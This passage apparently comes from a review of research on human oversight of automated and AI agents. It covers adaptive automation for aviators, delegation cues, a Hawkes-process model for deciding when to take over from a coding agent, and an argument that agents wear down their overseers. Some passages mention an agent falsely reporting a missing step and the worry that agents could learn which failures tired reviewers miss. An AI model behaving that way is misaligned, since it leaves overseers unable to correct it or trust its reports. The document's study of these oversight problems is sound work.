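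Doing a task by hand probably reminds people what a failure looks like and breaks their habit of ignoring the gauges. But it adds to their workload, and they may do the task worse than the machine would. If a subtask is hazardous, handing it back could also put the operator in danger. The operator could instead steer the agent's aircraft remotely for a few minutes to get the practice without that danger.

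#### Forced and voluntary handoffs

A handoff can also confuse people if they aren't ready for it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handing off subtasks with 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did the same four computer subtasks as in Ranes and colleagues' study, in four ten-minute rounds. A program estimated their workload from what was happening in the task. In two rounds, it automated a subtask when the estimate was too high and returned one to the aviator when the estimate was too low. In the other two, it only suggested the change by lighting up a switch, and the aviator decided.

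Aviators did better when they made the handoffs voluntarily than when the program forced them. They averaged 0.84 out of 1 on questions about their understanding of the situation, compared with 0.64, and scored 69% on the radio subtask, compared with 44%. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference in understanding. One example question asked which subtasks had recently been automated, which would be easier to answer for someone who had flipped the switches.

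With voluntary handoffs, aviators also spent less time looking at the fuel subtask while it was automated, about 13% of their viewing time compared with 26%. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could equally be complacency. The automation was set to perform at only about 80% to 85%, so it made mistakes, and the study did not measure how many the aviators caught.

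In half the rounds of the experiment, an extra panel showed the aviators the workload estimate and the limits that the program used to trigger a handoff. Vogl and colleagues conclude that this panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight.

The study's own averages mostly favor showing the panel. Only two workload measures differed significantly, multitasking efficiency and responses to warning lights, and the aviators did better on both with the panel. They also scored 0.63 on predicting what would happen next, compared with 0.29 without it. Their understanding of the current situation was a little worse with the panel (0.70 compared with 0.78), and their ratings of their own workload hardly changed. The researchers reversed the sign of some measures so that higher numbers meant more workload, which may explain the confusion.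 Unless the published averages are wrong, the case for hiding the panel is weak.

### Directing attention to the agent

A pilot who knows that an agent needs watching may still look at the wrong moment. A display could help by drawing the pilot's attention to the agent only when it needs watching, leaving them free for other work. Smith and Schnell tested an attention calibration system during live aerial combat maneuvers in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026). Agents appeared to fly the aircraft while participants worked on other combat tasks. With the system, participants did better at their tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower workload.

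These results are promising for pilots' productivity but are weaker evidence about over-reliance. A pilot who stopped watching the agent altogether might also do better at other tasks, trust it more and feel less busy. It matters more whether the system helps pilots notice when an agent makes a mistake, and higher trust doesn't show that it does.

Any display that alerts the user will sometimes give false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often cause these by ignoring how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose an agent goes wrong in one minute out of 200, and a warning system catches 90% of these minutes but also sounds in 5% of normal ones. Over 10,000 minutes, it gives 45 correct warnings and about 498 false ones, so only about one warning in 12 is real. Pilots may start to ignore the warnings, or switch off an agent that seems to need constant attention.

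### Showing the agent's record on similar tasks

People tend to carry their opinion of an agent from one task to the next, so *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes showing users how well each model has done on the kind of task they are about to delegate. These performance records come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one.

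Gu's system sorts requests into 30 types by meaning and calculates how often each model wins on each type and how often people declare a tie, which Gu treats as a sign of ambiguity or disagreement. The system shows users the type it has assigned to their request and lets them correct it. It then recommends the model with the best record on that type. If ties are common, it adds safeguards, such as a clarifying question or a second model to check the first one's work. Finally, it explains its choice and keeps a log.

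So far, Gu has tested only whether the task types carry useful information. Adding them improved predictions of which answer people would prefer and how difficult a request was. No users saw the cues, so the tests don't show whether the cues would lead people to delegate more sensibly.

The scores could also mislead people. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons is not necessarily right 70% of the time, since both answers may be wrong and voters may prefer the one that reads better. A tie can mean that a request was ambiguous, or so easy that both models got it right. Gu warns that high scores can lead to over-reliance, and wants the system to show a model's limitations alongside them. For a dangerous task, a record of successes and failures on similar missions would be much more useful than votes.

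### Deciding when to take back control

An agent's long-run record can't show whether it is currently performing worse than usual. Yan and colleagues published a model in November 2026 that uses recent errors to determine when a person should take over from a software agent and when to hand the work back.

In one example, a coding agent tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had inspected code that contained the step. In this model, the first error is a wrong action and the second is a wrong belief about the project. Either kind can make further errors of both kinds more likely. For example, a false statement can stay in the agent's working notes and mislead it later.

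#### How the model works

The model begins with a baseline error rate. Each error then raises the expected rate, and this increase fades with time. With one kind of error and a simple form of fading, the rule is

error rate now = baseline + sum over past errors of (increase per error × 0.5^(time since the error / half-life)).

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 errors an hour, each error raises the rate by one an hour, and that increase halves every 30 minutes. If the agent made one error half an hour ago and another just now, the expected rate is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1, or two errors an hour. Mathematicians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks.

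Next, the operator weighs the errors they could prevent against the cost of preventing them. In the simulations, checking reduces only the increase above baseline that earlier errors cause. Here, the two recent errors would directly cause about 0.8 more in the next hour. If a person who takes over prevents 80% of these, and each costs 20, taking over saves about 13. If an hour of the person's time costs 8 and each of the two handoffs costs 2, the total cost is 12, so taking over is just worthwhile. If the agent had made only the first error, taking over would save about 4, so the operator should let the agent continue.

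In the full model, the operator also chooses how carefully to check, and the calculation includes progress on the project and a penalty for unpredictable results. The operator sets how urgently to switch, and the switch happens after a random delay. Because of this delay, the model is unsuitable for emergencies, where Yan and colleagues say an operator may need an immediate override.

After an error-free period, the expected error rate falls and handing work back to the agent becomes worthwhile again. The handoff cost discourages the operator from switching back and forth after every small change, so it guards against using a good agent too little, as long as the other costs are realistic.

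#### Evidence from real agents

Yan and colleagues used records of real agents to test one part of the model, whether past errors help predict later ones. The first set of records came from coding agents working on five software projects. They fitted their model to some sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. It predicted the timing of these errors better than a similar model that ignored past errors. The improvement was roughly equivalent to giving each error a 21% higher probability.

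The second set covered 950 runs in which agents faced conflicting goals and constraints. Failures occurred in 270 of 9,017 decisions, and the error history again improved the predictions. In both sets, the 90% intervals excluded zero. However, the error labels for the coding sessions are provisional, and the researchers had already tried different versions of the analysis. The intervals do not account for either problem.

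Prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A difficult task could produce several errors that have no effect on each other. In that case, taking over might still make sense because a person might handle the task better, but correcting the first error wouldn't make later ones less likely. The model assumes that checking does make later errors less likely, and the agent records don't test that assumption.

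#### Results from simulations

The researchers tested the decisions only in a simulation they had built. They trained a program to choose when to switch and how much to check, using its record of when errors had happened. The scores below combine all the benefits and drawbacks, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Who is in control | Score when the agent starts | Score when the person starts |
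|---|---|---|
| Switching, with a memory of when errors happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

Remembering past errors helped the program. Without that memory, when the person started in control, it did worse than leaving the person in charge. But the simulation was designed to produce errors in clusters, which gave a program that could remember them an advantage. Two other learning methods did not benefit from the same memory.

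The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors had half their standard effect on later errors, and 73.6% of the time if they had 1.5 times that effect. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organization that misjudged these values could supervise the agent far too much or hardly at all.

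The model also assumes that the operator learns of each error promptly. It can't adjust for errors that go undetected, so a long run of them would look like a good reason to hand over more work. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays in detection could make continuous supervision more valuable.

### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

Yan and colleagues' model assumes a person who is expensive but always ready to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that real overseers become less capable the longer they use agents. It applies Bainbridge's point about industrial plants to software agents, and adds a way the agents themselves could make the problem worse.

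The argument begins with the workload of someone who uses an agent for their own work and also has to approve its actions, follow its plan and anticipate what could go wrong. The agent produces more text and actions than the person can review, and most approval requests are routine, so people start approving them without much thought. Their own skills also fade from lack of use.

Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the agent. If tired people approve confident summaries and simple plans, training will favor agents that produce them, which makes careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn which failures people tend to miss.

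#### How strong the evidence is

The first part of the argument has the best support. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their work with software agents. Some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests. The paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, cites the interviews as evidence of risky shortcuts.

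But Dhanorkar and Passi also found developers taking precautions. They set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Interviews at one point in time can't show whether these people had become better or worse at oversight.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI had lower brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they became worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) offer more direct evidence in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They found that people who had used the most automated of several aids had problems when they had to return to manual work, but their laboratory experiment can't show what happens over months or years on the job.

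It is plausible that when tired users keep approving an agent's work, their approvals train it to become harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues support this hypothesis with evidence that people prefer models that agree with them, but they have no example of it happening to an agent.

They also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorize in real time. The second is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that better tools would help, but say they can't cure the fatigue of long sessions. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown that agents are reliable enough to go without it.

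A more modest version of the third objection is harder to answer: as agents fail less often, people should check them less, and some loss of skill may be acceptable. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the remaining failures would do and whether anyone else could step in.

#### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents that are easier to oversee, and employers to protect overseers' attention and skills. The table lists some of their proposals and the likely drawback of each.

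| Problem | Proposed remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt the agent's view | Record their own decision before seeing the agent's | Slower work |
| Too many approval requests | Let the agent finish a unit of work, then review it as a whole | Mistakes can spread before the review |
| Attention fades | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts | More staff |
| Nobody knows whether reviewers are still alert | Plant known errors in the agent's work | Surveillance, and time spent on false problems |
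| Skills decline | Do the work regularly without AI | Lower output during practice |
| Reviewers gain from approving | Give the review to someone who doesn't benefit | A reviewer who may know the project less well |

The life-support experiments give some indirect support for planting errors, since a single failure made people much more watchful. Planted errors could also make a reliable agent seem unreliable, unless employers reveal them afterwards and leave them out of the agent's record. For physical agents, employers would have to plant errors in a simulator or make sure they could do no harm, because a fake fault in a bomb-disposal robot might lead its operator to approach the bomb.

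The researchers recognize other drawbacks. Employers might use data on reviewers' attention to judge their performance, and reviewers might then learn to look attentive. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. An operator who has to justify every approval could decide that delegating is not worth the trouble.

Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of skill loss in different workplaces, audits of whether existing agents support the oversight they depend on, and tests of the proposed remedies. One useful study would spend a year following people who oversee agents, with half of them randomly assigned to work without AI one day a week. Researchers could test everyone on similar planted errors at the start and end of the year, each time after a night's rest so that tiredness isn't mistaken for lost skill. If only the people without regular practice working without AI got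 worse at finding the errors, that would be good evidence that working with agents erodes oversight skills and that such practice preserves them.
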